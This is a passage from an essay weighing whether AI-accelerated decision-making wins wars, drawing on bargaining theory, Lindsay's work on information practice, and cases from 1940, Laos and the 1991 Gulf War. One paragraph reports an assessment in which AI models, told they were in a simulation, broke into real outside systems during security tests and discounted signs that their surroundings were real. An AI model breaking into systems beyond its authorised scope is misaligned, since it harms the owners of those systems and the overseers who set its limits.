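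An enemy can also lengthen the cycle. Beaumont (2026), writing on Ukraine's strikes on Russian supply lines near Crimea, argues that logistics is now a terrain to fight over, not just a background condition. If an enemy destroys half the invented brigade's trucks and supplying takes eight hours instead of four, the cycle grows by four hours to sixteen. Making decisions in one minute would recover less than one of those four hours.

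Better planning does not guarantee better results either. *War of the accountants* (van Creveld, 2023), the chapter on the Normandy campaign, finds no very clear connection between how much armies prepared and how well they did. Napoleon launched his successful campaigns of 1805 and 1809 with almost no preparation, then prepared for Russia more thoroughly than anyone before him and lost. Russia was a far harder target, so the comparison does not show that preparation is useless. It does suggest that AI would help more by quickly producing a new plan when a bridge goes down than by making the original plan more detailed.

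### Whether small savings compound

An 8 per cent saving may still matter if its effects accumulate. Watts himself thought that feedback could give small advantages in friction huge consequences, and he cited air combat as evidence.

Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose two equal forces fight until one has nothing left, and each loses strength in proportion to the enemy's surviving strength. If one side's cycle is 8 per cent shorter, it can strike 9 per cent more often. That side destroys the other and keeps nearly 29 per cent of its own strength.

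By the same arithmetic, the slower side could cancel the advantage by starting with only 4 to 5 per cent more troops. In real campaigns, events such as the arrival of reserves also interrupt the feedback. Compounding is a good reason to want a faster force, other things being equal, but it gives little reason to expect speed to outweigh ordinary differences in numbers and supply.

### Bargaining and resolve

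Even an army that wins most of its battles needs the enemy government to stop fighting. Political scientists often analyse this with the bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a destructive way to settle a dispute that the two sides could instead settle by agreement.

Suppose states A and B both claim a territory that each values at 100 points. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and taking all of it. Whoever wins, the fighting itself would lose A 10 points and B 15. A therefore expects 50 points from war and B expects 25, so both do better with any settlement that gives A between 50 and 75. If *p* is A's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are what A and B lose by fighting as shares of the territory's value, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Because fighting always involves such losses, the range always exists. In this model, wars happen because the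 sides misjudge each other's strength or losses from fighting, or doubt that the other will keep an agreement.

Lindsay asked how AI would affect each part of the model, assuming for the sake of argument that it makes armies fight better. If A's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent and B knows it, the range rises to between 60 and 85. B should then concede more, so A gains without fighting.

But AI may also lower the costs of war by keeping soldiers out of danger. If each side's costs fall to 2 points, the range of acceptable deals narrows to between 68 and 72, so a small misjudgement can prevent a deal. B may not know that A has become stronger, because many plans for military AI rely on speed, stealth and surprise, which A cannot reveal without helping B to prepare. If B still puts A's chances at 60 per cent, it will concede at most 62 points, while A will accept no less than 68, so they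 fight. At the old costs, the same mistake would have left plenty of room for a deal.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. AI that destroys enemy forces more efficiently raises B's costs and widens the range. AI may also change what states want, for instance by making Taiwan's chip factories more valuable to the United States. Lindsay concluded that the overall effect is indeterminate. This is weaker than sceptics might like, because it rules out confident predictions of peace or stalemate as well as of easy victory.

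The model represents resolve, or willingness to bear costs, by how much each side values the prize. If the territory matters three times as much to B, a war that would have cost it 15 per cent of the prize's value now costs 5 per cent. Even if A has a 70 per cent chance of winning, B will then concede at most 75 points, the same as before A acquired its AI. Lindsay's historical examples are the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, which The Nation also cited.

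Lindsay also thinks that cheap automated force may look like weak resolve. A state that sends robots may be using its most effective weapon, or it may be unwilling to lose people, and the target cannot tell which. The target may attack civilians to find out how much pain the other side will bear. Lindsay cites research on Pakistan by Erik Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh, who found that militants under drone attack tended to carry out more attacks on civilians. That finding fits his explanation, but militants might also turn to civilians because drones make it harder to reach soldiers.

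Amy Zegart of Stanford takes nearly the opposite view. In CISAC's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she argues that in long wars resolve is "more about sustaining than initiating action", so a threat may be more credible if a state can keep carrying it out for years. Her argument applies best where the target has no drones of its own. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* likewise argues that autonomous weapons can help a stronger state make credible threats against a weaker one, but that they have different implications when the states are relatively equal.

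Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto found that armed drones do serious harm to terrorists but are still "poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism" (quoted in Atlantic Council, *Grieco in International Politics*, 2021). One reason is that drones make it harder to assure a target that the attacks will stop if it gives in. Letting an AI system choose when to strike could make this harder still, because the government would be promising restraint on the system's behalf.

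Most of this evidence comes from drone campaigns against militants, so it is a poor guide to conflict between two states that both have autonomous forces. It also has more to do with how little the attacker risks than with speed, so a fleet of slow robots would raise the same doubts about resolve as a fast one.

### Winning before endurance counts

Resolve matters only if the losing side can keep fighting, and a fast enough defeat may leave it unable to. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, before France could use its greater resources. Advocates of speed can fairly say that theories of endurance do not fit such a war.

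But the same victory left Germany with an undefeated enemy. Watts points out that some 338,000 Allied troops, most of them British, escaped through Dunkirk to fight again. Part of Iraq's Republican Guard also escaped in 1991, and when it threatened Kuwait again in October 1994, American troops had to return.

In *The Future of Conflict*, Hammes (2016) warns that leaders in century after century have started wars they "knew" would be short and have suffered for it. He is describing the leaders who were wrong, and some short wars do go to plan. His warning is therefore more a reason to distrust a leader's confidence than proof that quick victories are rare.

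Quick victories also depend on what commanders decide, not only on how fast they decide. After crossing the Meuse in May 1940, the German general Heinz Guderian pressed on with less than two-thirds of his force and ignored the threat to his flanks. On the first evening of the 1991 ground offensive, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks consulted his three division commanders and halted his corps until daybreak, against the wishes of his commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf. If software had helped Franks reach the same decision in one minute, the corps would still have stopped for the night.

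## Organization and judgment in the use of information technology

Commanders also need an accurate picture of the enemy, and a network can spread a wrong picture as quickly as a right one. Jon Lindsay, the political scientist who applied the bargaining model to AI, had earlier served as a US Navy intelligence officer during the wars in Kosovo and Iraq. In *Information Technology and Military Power* (Lindsay, 2020), he asked why forces with advanced weapons and networks still get bogged down. He attributed much of the problem to "information practice", meaning how the people in a force use their technology to keep maps, databases and screens accurate.

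When the two no longer match, the result is what Lindsay calls information friction. During the Kosovo war in 1999, for example, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had chosen the wrong building, even though the bombs hit the point they were aimed at.

### Constrained and unconstrained problems

Lindsay's theory has two variables. The first is the problem the enemy sets, which is constrained if it involves a few well-defined things that change little, and unconstrained if it is ambiguous and keeps changing. The second is how the force handles information, which is institutionalized if everyone follows standard procedures, and organic if units improvise. Combining the two variables gives four kinds of information practice.

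| | Institutionalized solution | Organic solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained problem** | Managed practice: the procedures fit the enemy | Problematic practice: units improvise needlessly and get in each other's way |
| **Unconstrained problem** | Insulated practice: the procedures no longer fit, and the staff may not notice | Adaptive practice: units find out what works |

Managed and adaptive practice help a force fight, while the two mismatches hinder it. The embassy bombing fits problematic practice, because the air campaign was tightly constrained but the staffs running it did not coordinate their information.

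Lindsay's example of adaptive practice is FalconView, a mapping program for planning flights. Susan Landau, a computer scientist who reviewed the book for Grossman's *Book Review*, recounts that the air force's official planning computers once took four people to lift. During the 1991 Gulf War they were scarce and often broke down. National Guard pilots and programmers at the Georgia Institute of Technology then wrote a simpler program for ordinary personal computers, and by 2009 it had 45,000 military users.

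No arrangement works for long, because the enemy reacts. In *Roundtable XII-9* (Grauer, Biddle and colleagues, 2021), Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, sets out the cycle Lindsay expects. A hypothetical garrison comes under rocket fire from the same three fields every night. Headquarters sets up a standard watch on the fields and stops most of the attacks, which is managed practice. The enemy starts firing from garages at odd hours while the garrison goes on watching the fields, which is insulated practice. After some losses, each company starts keeping its own map of suspicious garages. This adaptive practice works. The enemy then settles on the few launching methods that survive best, which makes it predictable again. The separate maps now do more harm than good, and one company shells a garage that another is searching. This is problematic practice, and headquarters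 ends it by imposing a single map.

In this theory, the speed of learning matters most. Suppose the enemy changes its methods every three months. A garrison that needs two months to notice and adjust understands the enemy's current methods for only one month in three. If it learns in one month, that rises to two months in three. Issuing each order in a minute instead of an hour would not change either figure.

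### Radar in the Battle of Britain

Lindsay's example of managed practice is the Battle of Britain in 1940, which is also the case of his that best supports advocates of speed. British radar stations detected German aircraft over the sea, and observers at about 1,000 posts watched for them. Intercepted signals provided more information. The Royal Air Force's Fighter Command combined the reports and directed its fighters towards the raids.

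It had little time to do so. If radar picked up bombers 80 miles from their target, flying at 200 miles an hour, they would arrive in 24 minutes. If the fighters needed 15 minutes to take off and climb, headquarters would have nine minutes to collect the reports, sort out the contradictions and give the order in time to stop the bombers reaching their target.

People did the sorting and made the decisions, and thousands of them supported the pilots from the ground. They could work quickly because Britain had prepared for decades to meet this kind of attack. As Lindsay puts it, the British had planned to fight the last war and "the Germans obligingly gave it to them". The German air force had the harder and less constrained task of working out what to bomb to defeat a country.

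That difference makes it hard to say how much the information system contributed. Britain was fighting over its own territory and only had to avoid losing. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of international security who took part in the roundtable, thinks the outcome depended as much on psychology and politics as on technology. Still, fighters cannot intercept a raid if the warning comes too late, so fast warning and fast orders were probably necessary, and the British achieved both with people giving the orders.

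### Special operations in Anbar

Lindsay's example of insulated practice is a special operations task force, built around Navy SEALs, with which he served in Iraq's Anbar province in 2007 and 2008. The insurgency there was closely tied to tribal politics, but the task force favoured "direct action" (raids to kill or capture insurgents) over negotiating with local people. Its computers and databases helped it find more people to raid.

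Cronin's review describes the information behind those raids. Analysts rotated every six months. Few spoke Arabic, and most relied on translation machines or on interpreters who may have had their own agendas. Reports misspelled names and left out tribal ties. Staff turned these reports into network charts that looked impressive on the wall but resembled giant hairballs. Headquarters watched the raids on live video, but few people checked afterwards whether a raid had caught the right man.

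The task force's official cycle had five steps: find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse. According to Lindsay, the task force rarely took the last two. If each step takes a day, a force that stops after the third can raid every three days instead of every five, a two-thirds increase in the rate of raids. But it has not really raised its tempo, because it no longer completes the cycle, and it has stopped finding out whether the raids make the province calmer. Hegseth's monthly reports on cycle time could encourage the same shortcut unless they also record whether anyone assessed the results.

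US Marines nearby used less technology, but they patrolled among the population and could check and correct what they heard. This suggests that organization mattered more than equipment, but the comparison is brief. Derek Reveron, another of the reviewers Grossman introduces, wanted a full chapter on conventional forces in the same area. He asked whether the task force had failed or was just doing its share while others did the policing, and why the strategy was not at fault. The Marines also have a strong combat culture, so that alone cannot explain why the SEALs kept raiding.

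Lindsay was a staff officer responsible for indirect action in a unit that cared most about raids, so he was not a neutral observer, and he raised the possibility of bias himself. But Biddle, who had spent time in many headquarters in Iraq and Afghanistan, wrote that everything in the Anbar chapter rang true.

### How much four cases can prove

Biddle was less satisfied with the book as a test of the theory. He could not tell whether Lindsay meant the cases as tests or as illustrations, and he thought they did not control well enough for other causes. He also noted that Lindsay never says how much information practice matters to victory compared with numbers, firepower, morale or supply. Biddle has a rival explanation, since his best-known theory attributes victory to force employment, but anyone who wants to know whether faster information wins wars still needs an answer to his question.

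Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a security scholar at ETH Zürich, objected in the same roundtable that Lindsay had picked cases that fit his framework rather than ones that might challenge it. Most of the cases illustrate only one kind of practice, so they cannot show that forces cycle through all four.

Lindsay's chapter on American drone strikes follows one system through several changes. Officers first used the armed Predator drone to get around military bureaucracy, and poor coordination led to some tragic errors. The Obama administration added layers of review to control these errors. The Trump administration then cut back the review, and the rate of civilian casualties rose. The rise is a warning against removing approvals to speed up strikes, although the targets and locations may also have changed.

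In his reply to Grauer and colleagues, Lindsay largely accepted the criticism. He had studied military units from the inside, as an ethnographer would, and he agreed that this method is better for building a theory than for testing one. He called good information practice necessary but not sufficient for military performance, and acknowledged that a force can win despite serious information problems if its enemy has worse ones. He expects defeat and information friction to occur together, partly because failures of supply, training and morale also cause information problems. But then they would occur together even if the friction had not caused the defeat, so this pattern would be weak evidence for the theory.

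The theory could also become circular, as Boyd's did. If a researcher calls a problem unconstrained because the standard procedures failed, no case can count against the theory. A fair test would classify the problem and the procedures before the researcher learns who won. Until someone runs such a test, we know from Anbar that a force can run a busy targeting operation without learning from it, but not how often this happens.

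### Prediction and judgment

Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb then asked what AI would change. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, such as whether a shape under some trees is a rocket launcher. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

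Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this will raise the value of data and judgment, because when the price of one good falls, people want more of whatever they use with it. Cheaper bread, for example, raises the demand for butter.

A formula separates prediction from judgment. Let *p* be the probability that the shape is a launcher, *B* the value of destroying a launcher, and *C* the harm done by striking something else. A strike is worth making if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). Suppose software estimates *p* at 90 per cent and a commander sets *B* at 10 and *C* at 50. The threshold is 83 per cent, so the commander strikes. If a school is nearby and the commander sets *C* at 200, the threshold rises to 95 per cent and the commander holds fire. A better sensor can improve the estimate of *p*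 but not the choice of *C*, which depends on law, politics and conscience.

If commanders can fix *B* and *C* in advance, a machine can apply a single judgment to thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect full automation where data are plentiful and goals are clear, mostly in logistics and administration. If the goals are clear but the data are poor, automation is risky because a weapon may fire on civilians or friendly troops. Intelligence and planning often have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so people and machines need to work together. In strategy and command, the data are usually poor and the judgments difficult, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think people have the advantage there.

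Good data and sound judgment tend to be scarce in war. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an apocryphal story about officials who fed a computer all their data on the Vietnam War and asked when America would win. After the weekend, they found a card that read "You won in 1965". In the roundtable on Lindsay's book, the historian Paul Edwards recalls that units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy casualties under pressure from above, and that computer analysis then made the figures look authoritative.

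Like White, Goldfarb and Lindsay worry that the enemy will feed in false data and use unfamiliar tactics. They also expect opponents to present targets that are more controversial to strike. An enemy that puts its launchers beside schools raises *C* without changing *p*, so even perfect recognition software would not restore the old advantage.

For these reasons they question the common belief that AI will speed up combat. If some operations become faster, more people have to coordinate, and wars may drag on while the two sides attack each other's data, alliances and political support. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, likewise expect uncertainty, organizational friction and chronic controversy. These forecasts rest on economic reasoning and military history, and Goldfarb and Lindsay allow that war may instead become faster and more volatile.

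Their economics also leaves out the possibility that an army may not provide the extra judgment it needs. If software proposes 300 targets an hour and an officer needs two minutes to examine each, the headquarters needs ten officers. A headquarters with only one can examine 30 targets an hour and leave the rest, or it can stop examining them properly. The task force in Anbar had a similar choice and kept raiding.

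### Explaining something new

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* that AI will be of limited use in command at any level, and that neither more data nor more computing power can change this. In their view, machine learning relies on induction, which draws conclusions from past cases, while command depends on abduction, which infers an explanation for something new.

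Suppose an enemy's trucks have left the front on forty nights, and each time a withdrawal followed. On the forty-first night, an officer reasoning by induction expects another withdrawal. A second officer notices that the trucks now have their headlights on. A retreating army would hide its departure, so the second officer infers that the enemy wants to be seen leaving and is preparing an attack. The second officer had to think of that explanation, because nothing in the earlier forty nights contained it.

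The argument relies on a low estimate of what AI could become. In a note, Hunter and Bowen cite Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI* for the view that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research could lead to it. In *Neocentaur*, published by the Modern War Institute, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College apply the argument to newer systems. They write that generative AI will hold back novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances because it learns from existing knowledge.

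Models have since done well on a test of roughly this ability. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into small, game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so the player has to guess how things work, act on the guess and revise it. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every environment and that the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the same standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

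These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that machine learning cannot explain the unfamiliar. The gap between Astra's two results also supports Lindsay's broader point, because the same model did much better when engineers changed the arrangements around it.

A defender of Hunter and Bowen could say that models only imitate abduction. *LLMs for theory-building*, a newsletter essay, explains how the imitation might work. A model can make a thousand guesses and keep whichever one passes a check. This suits programming, where a compiler rejects code that breaks its rules, and mathematics, where other software can check a proof. The essay quotes mathematicians who suggested, after the unit distance conjecture in geometry was disproved, that AI may be able to persist with difficult work that would overwhelm people.

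A model cannot check its explanation of the enemy's headlights the way it can check code with a compiler. It might list fifty possibilities, including the right one, and have no way to choose among them until a drone flies over or the attack begins. But a human officer cannot check the guess either, so the model should be compared with real commanders, who also misread new situations. The Americans in the Philippines, for example, wrongly believed that Japan's fighters could not reach them. The essay adds that practice in fields with checkable answers seems to improve models' reasoning in other fields.

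ARC-AGI-3 is still much easier than war in one respect, because nobody is trying to deceive the player about what kind of game it is. Models can do badly when their instructions are false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An enemy would have good reason to encourage the same mistake. Anthropic also blamed reckless pursuit of the task, so better reasoning alone might not have prevented the break-ins.

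Barry and Wilcox use a broader definition of abduction, "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". No test could show that a machine or a general has that ability, because nobody can infer what is unknowable. Under that definition, the argument is mostly about how uncertain war is and has little to do with the limits of machine learning.

### Which objections will last

Some sceptical arguments would hold even if AI were excellent, but those that depend on AI being weak can go out of date within months. Military Strategy Magazine, for instance, reports that language models in Army War College experiments lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. Those weaknesses may have justified keeping the models out of planning at the time, but someone would have to repeat the experiments with each new generation.

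| Sceptical argument | Would better AI weaken it? |
|---|---|
| Language models calculate badly and cannot reason about terrain (Military Strategy Magazine) | Yes |
| Machine learning cannot explain new situations (Hunter and Bowen) | Yes, and it already has |
| Data from war are scarce and the enemy corrupts them (Goldfarb and Lindsay) | Partly, though the enemy's methods of deception may improve too |
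| Somebody has to decide what each outcome is worth (Goldfarb and Lindsay) | No |
| Organizations collect the information that suits their habits (Lindsay) | Partly |
| Better fighting does not settle what each side will accept (Lindsay) | No, because the argument already assumes that AI improves fighting |

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, combines both kinds of argument in *AI, Automation, and War* (King, 2025). He mainly argues that armed forces use AI to process data faster and on a larger scale than humans can, and that it will not replace human commanders. He drew on interviews with 126 people from armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies, according to India's World's *AI, Automation, and War*. These interviews are good evidence of how institutions were using AI at the time, and King sensibly limits his forecast to about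 five years.

The historian Kaushik Roy, reviewing the book in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, reports King's view that computers are good only at processing data quickly and that people must interpret the results. That was already a doubtful description of the best models by late 2026. King's political argument is more durable. A commander has to judge the political consequences of a strike, negotiate with diplomats and persuade superiors. Software could help the commander prepare for those conversations, but the diplomats and superiors would still want to deal with someone who can be held responsible for the strike.

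King also thinks AI is giving more influence to technology entrepreneurs than to machines. In a review of *AI, Automation, and War*, Freedman (2026) highlights the book's account of how armed forces came to rely on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir. If a contractor's engineers choose the labels and default thresholds in a targeting system, they make some of the judgments that Goldfarb and Lindsay assign to soldiers and politicians.

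Better AI could also partly answer the objections about organizations. A current model could have translated Arabic for the task force in Anbar, matched different spellings of the same name, tidied the files and written an assessment after every raid. That would have fixed many of the faults Cronin lists. But it would not have made commanders who wanted more raids act on an assessment that the raids were failing. *From Reliability to Fit* similarly argues that, for AI that generates plans or predicts what an enemy will do, the model's reliability alone matters less than whether the people and machines together can understand and adapt to a changing situation.

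Even the lasting objections do not require a person to approve every action. A commander can make the judgment beforehand, as White proposes, provided the data are good and the enemy cannot change what is at stake before the weapon fires.

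## Past wars in which one side had faster information and command

Long before AI, some armies knew more than their enemies and gave orders sooner. Their wars are useful for testing the theories but easy to misread.

If the records are good, a single campaign can show how a late order led to the loss of a bridge, but not how often that happens, and the campaigns officers study are not a fair sample. Suppose that in 100 wars speed made no difference, so the faster side won 50 and lost 50. Ten ended within two months, and since nobody can win that quickly at a slow pace, the faster side won all ten. It won 40 of the other 90 and lost 50. An officer who reads only about the ten quick victories will conclude that speed wins wars. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by reading only about long insurgencies.

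Famous victories make it harder to judge how much speed matters. Collins (1992), in *Desert Storm and the Lessons of Learning*, predicted that policymakers would draw lessons from the 1991 Gulf War as they had from "1914", "Munich" and "Vietnam". The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* describes how American generals then presented the Gulf War as a model of future war. Most of the wars cited in this debate, with France in 1940 the main exception, also matched a rich, well-trained force against a much weaker one, so it is hard to separate the effect of speed from those of money, weapons and skill.

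### France in 1940

The German offensive of May 1940 is the strongest case for advocates of tempo. Germany attacked on 10 May, crossed the River Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best Allied armies in Belgium, even though the two sides had similar numbers of troops and the Allies had more tanks.

French command was slow. General Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, worked outside Paris in a headquarters without a radio transmitter and sent many of his orders by telephone or motorcycle. The historian Marc Bloch, who served as a French staff officer in the spring of 1940, complained in *Strange Defeat* that headquarters had worked too slowly throughout.

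At Sedan, the French lost a real chance to counterattack because of the delay. They began moving reserve infantry and tanks forward on 13 May, when most of the Germans who had crossed the river were infantry. Only about half of the French force was ready to attack the next morning, and by then German tanks were crossing too.

The German high command was not especially quick either. It ordered General Guderian to halt on 17 May, and his superiors let him continue, officially on reconnaissance, only after he offered to resign. A week later Hitler approved another halt, outside Dunkirk. The Germans' speed came mostly from officers near the front who acted without waiting for orders, a habit their army had cultivated since the nineteenth century. *Some Cautionary Thoughts on Information Warfare* (DiNardo and Hughes, 1995) explains that the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke relied on his subordinates'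 initiative because the telegraph could not carry orders to them quickly enough. He thought the unluckiest commander was one with "a telegraph wire attached to his back".

Historians give other causes for the French defeat, and one of the most important is where the reserves were placed. At the start of the campaign, Gamelin sent the Seventh Army, which included some of his best mobile divisions, towards the Netherlands. Winston Churchill flew to Paris on 16 May and asked where the strategic reserve was. By Churchill's account, Gamelin replied that there was none.

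Suppose, to use invented numbers, that headquarters needed two days to decide and the nearest reserve army needed five more to reach Sedan. Help would arrive after seven days, or after five if the decision were instant. If the army had been stationed two days' march from Sedan, help would have arrived after four days even with the slow decision.

Surprise also mattered. The historian Ernest May argued in *Strange Victory* that France would probably not have fallen as it did if Allied leaders had taken the danger of an attack through the Ardennes seriously. French planners also assumed that the Germans would stop at the Meuse for several days to bring up heavy artillery, but the Germans bombed the far bank from the air instead. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) lists the campaign among those that skilled armies won with inferior technology, and DiNardo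 and Hughes trace the German tactics to the last years of the First World War.

Speed was still a large part of why the Germans won. At the tactical level it helped them hold their bridgehead, and at the operational level it let them encircle the Allied armies before Gamelin could bring his troops back. The strategic result was enormous but incomplete, because Britain fought on. The Germans probably could not have won in six weeks with a slow advance, but even a fast one might have failed if the French had kept reserves behind Sedan.

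### Trucks and sensors in Laos

By 1966 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. The North supplied its forces in the South largely along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads through Laos, and McNamara wanted another way to stop those supplies. A group of university scientists proposed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors. The part that went into service in Laos became known as Igloo White.

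Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the system worked. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the trail. Some hung in the trees and picked up the sound of engines and voices, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibrations. Planes circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where analysts used two of the most powerful computers then available to work out where a convoy was going and when it would arrive. Strike aircraft could sometimes reach the convoy in five minutes. Because the sensors could not locate each truck exactly, the aircraft used weapons that covered a whole stretch of road.

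The air force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over four dry seasons, according to *The War against Trucks*, an official air force history (Nalty 2005). Few people in Washington believed the figures. Senate staff pointed out that the claim for one year exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent, which would leave 11,500 of the 46,000. Eduard Mark, an air force historian, later defended the claims as a reasonable starting point because they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported.

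Nalty doubts that the imports prove much. The biggest increase came in 1971, when North Vietnam's imports of all kinds nearly tripled, and he thinks Hanoi was more likely preparing for its 1972 offensive than replacing trucks it had lost. The published figures also do not separate the trucks that the sensors found from those that aircrews found themselves. General Alton Slay doubted anyone could prove that one of the main sensor-guided techniques had killed "a single truck".

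The amount of supplies that got through is a better measure of the bombing's effect than the number of trucks stopped. Thomas Thayer, who had analysed the war for the Pentagon, suggested that only about five of every 100 tonnes of cargo North Vietnam imported started down the trail, and that more than two-thirds of that reached the battlefield. Even if a third was lost on the way, Hanoi could have delivered the full five tonnes by sending 7.5. It had plenty to spare, and its allies paid for much of what the bombing destroyed.

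The North Vietnamese also adapted. They played recordings of truck noises to the microphones and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool chemical sensors. They ran convoys in the late afternoon, during a gap between day and night patrols caused partly by American ground crews changing shifts. Above all, they kept building roads that the Americans did not know about. In 1972 their tanks appeared in South Vietnam after coming all the way down the trail undetected. C. V. Sturdevant, an air force analyst, concluded that the sensors had worked but had covered only the known roads.

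Herman Gilster, another air force analyst whom Nalty also discusses, gave a more favourable account. He argued that much less cargo got through in the last two dry-season campaigns, and that the North may have attacked in 1972 because its stocks were shrinking. But he accepted that a small amount of cargo could be enough as long as Hanoi chose when to fight. Once it committed its army to continuous battle, it used up supplies quickly and air attacks hurt it more.

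At the tactical level, Igloo White's five-minute response helped aircraft catch convoys, but only on roads the Americans were watching. Similar sensors helped the Marines track the enemy around their besieged base at Khe Sanh in 1968. At the operational level, the campaign made supply more expensive and perhaps changed the timing of offensives, but it did not prevent them. The United States spent about $2 billion setting up Igloo White and another $200 million a year running it.

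### The Gulf War of 1991

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait had far better information than its enemy, and many people concluded that information had won the war. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) offers a different explanation for why the coalition lost so few people. Of the 795,000 troops the coalition sent against an army of hundreds of thousands, 240 died in the attack. That loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland or France in 1939–40. Even the best published forecast of losses was three times too high.

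Biddle found that the usual explanations did not fit the evidence. Bombing had not destroyed the Iraqi army. About 2,000 of its tanks survived, and the crews of at least 600 fought back. Superior American tanks could not explain the result either, since the Marines used tanks from the 1960s and lost fewer than the US Army did. The coalition had swept around the Iraqi flank, but its main battles with the Republican Guard were frontal attacks on prepared positions.

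He answered that advanced technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. A skilled attacker with modern weapons could exploit errors that would have harmed the Iraqis much less in earlier wars, but the same weapons would have achieved far less without those errors.

Much of his evidence comes from the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On 26 February, in a sandstorm, an American cavalry regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade. The regiment was supposed to find the main Iraqi defences and hold them in place for heavier forces. Captain H. R. McMaster, who had nine tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles, attacked immediately. In about 40 minutes his troop hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one Bradley.

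McMaster's quick decision helped, but the Iraqis had made his task much easier. They had parked their tanks on the surface behind piles of loose sand. The piles marked their positions on the flat desert and did not stop American shells. Their outposts gave no warning of the attack, though a one-word radio message would have been enough. After weeks of bombing, many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for another air raid and run for their shelters.

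The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation and reran it under different conditions. The table shows American losses out of a force of 68 armoured vehicles.

| American thermal sights | American air supremacy | Iraqi tanks dug in properly | Iraqi outposts give warning | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 (conditions as in 1991) |
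| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | About 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
| No | Yes | No | No | 16 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 39 |
| No | No | No | No | 40 |

Correcting one of the two Iraqi mistakes made little difference while the Americans had all their technology, but correcting both raised American losses about twenty-five-fold. In another run, with conditions otherwise as in 1991, the Americans arrived strung out in small groups, as a poorly trained force might, and lost more than 25 vehicles.

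None of these runs changed how quickly anyone at headquarters made decisions, so they cannot measure the value of decision speed directly. They do show that timely information can matter a great deal in a single fight. When the Americans had no thermal sights and the Iraqi tanks were on the surface, warning the Iraqis raised American losses from 16 vehicles to 39. Biddle acknowledged that simulation is not reality and used it alongside historical evidence. For example, American units with modern equipment usually lost exercises in the Mojave Desert to highly skilled opponents who simulated Soviet-built tanks. Fighting repeatedly on the same ground must also have helped those opponents.

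In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) answered several analysts who disputed his account. Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough by itself. He noted that Marines with older equipment had defeated an Iraqi attack at Burqan without loss, and that American tanks at Wadi al-Batin had survived direct hits at close range. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. He added that the Iraqis at Wadi al-Batin were poor shots, with at least 76 tanks scoring between four and eleven hits in total, and that they still destroyed four American tanks.

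Biddle also objected that Press was explaining why the war was one-sided, not why coalition losses were lower than in any comparable war. That is a fair defence of Biddle's theory, but Press's broader question may be more useful for understanding what decides wars. The coalition would very probably have freed Kuwait even if it had lost ten times as many people.

Two other critics, Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, came closer to the case for information by crediting the coalition's better "situation awareness", or grasp of what was happening. They wrote that air power had "blinded, bloodied, pinned down, and frustrated" the Iraqis. (This is the same Watts who argued that technology cannot abolish friction.) Biddle answered that the supposedly blinded army had moved roughly five divisions into the path of the main American attack after the ground war began. The Iraqis had also surprised the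 coalition at Khafji and Burqan, though they lost both battles. He thought the theory too vague to test, but agreed that seeing the battlefield accurately is important. Thermal sights are themselves a way of getting information first, but Biddle's point is that they find only what the enemy leaves exposed.

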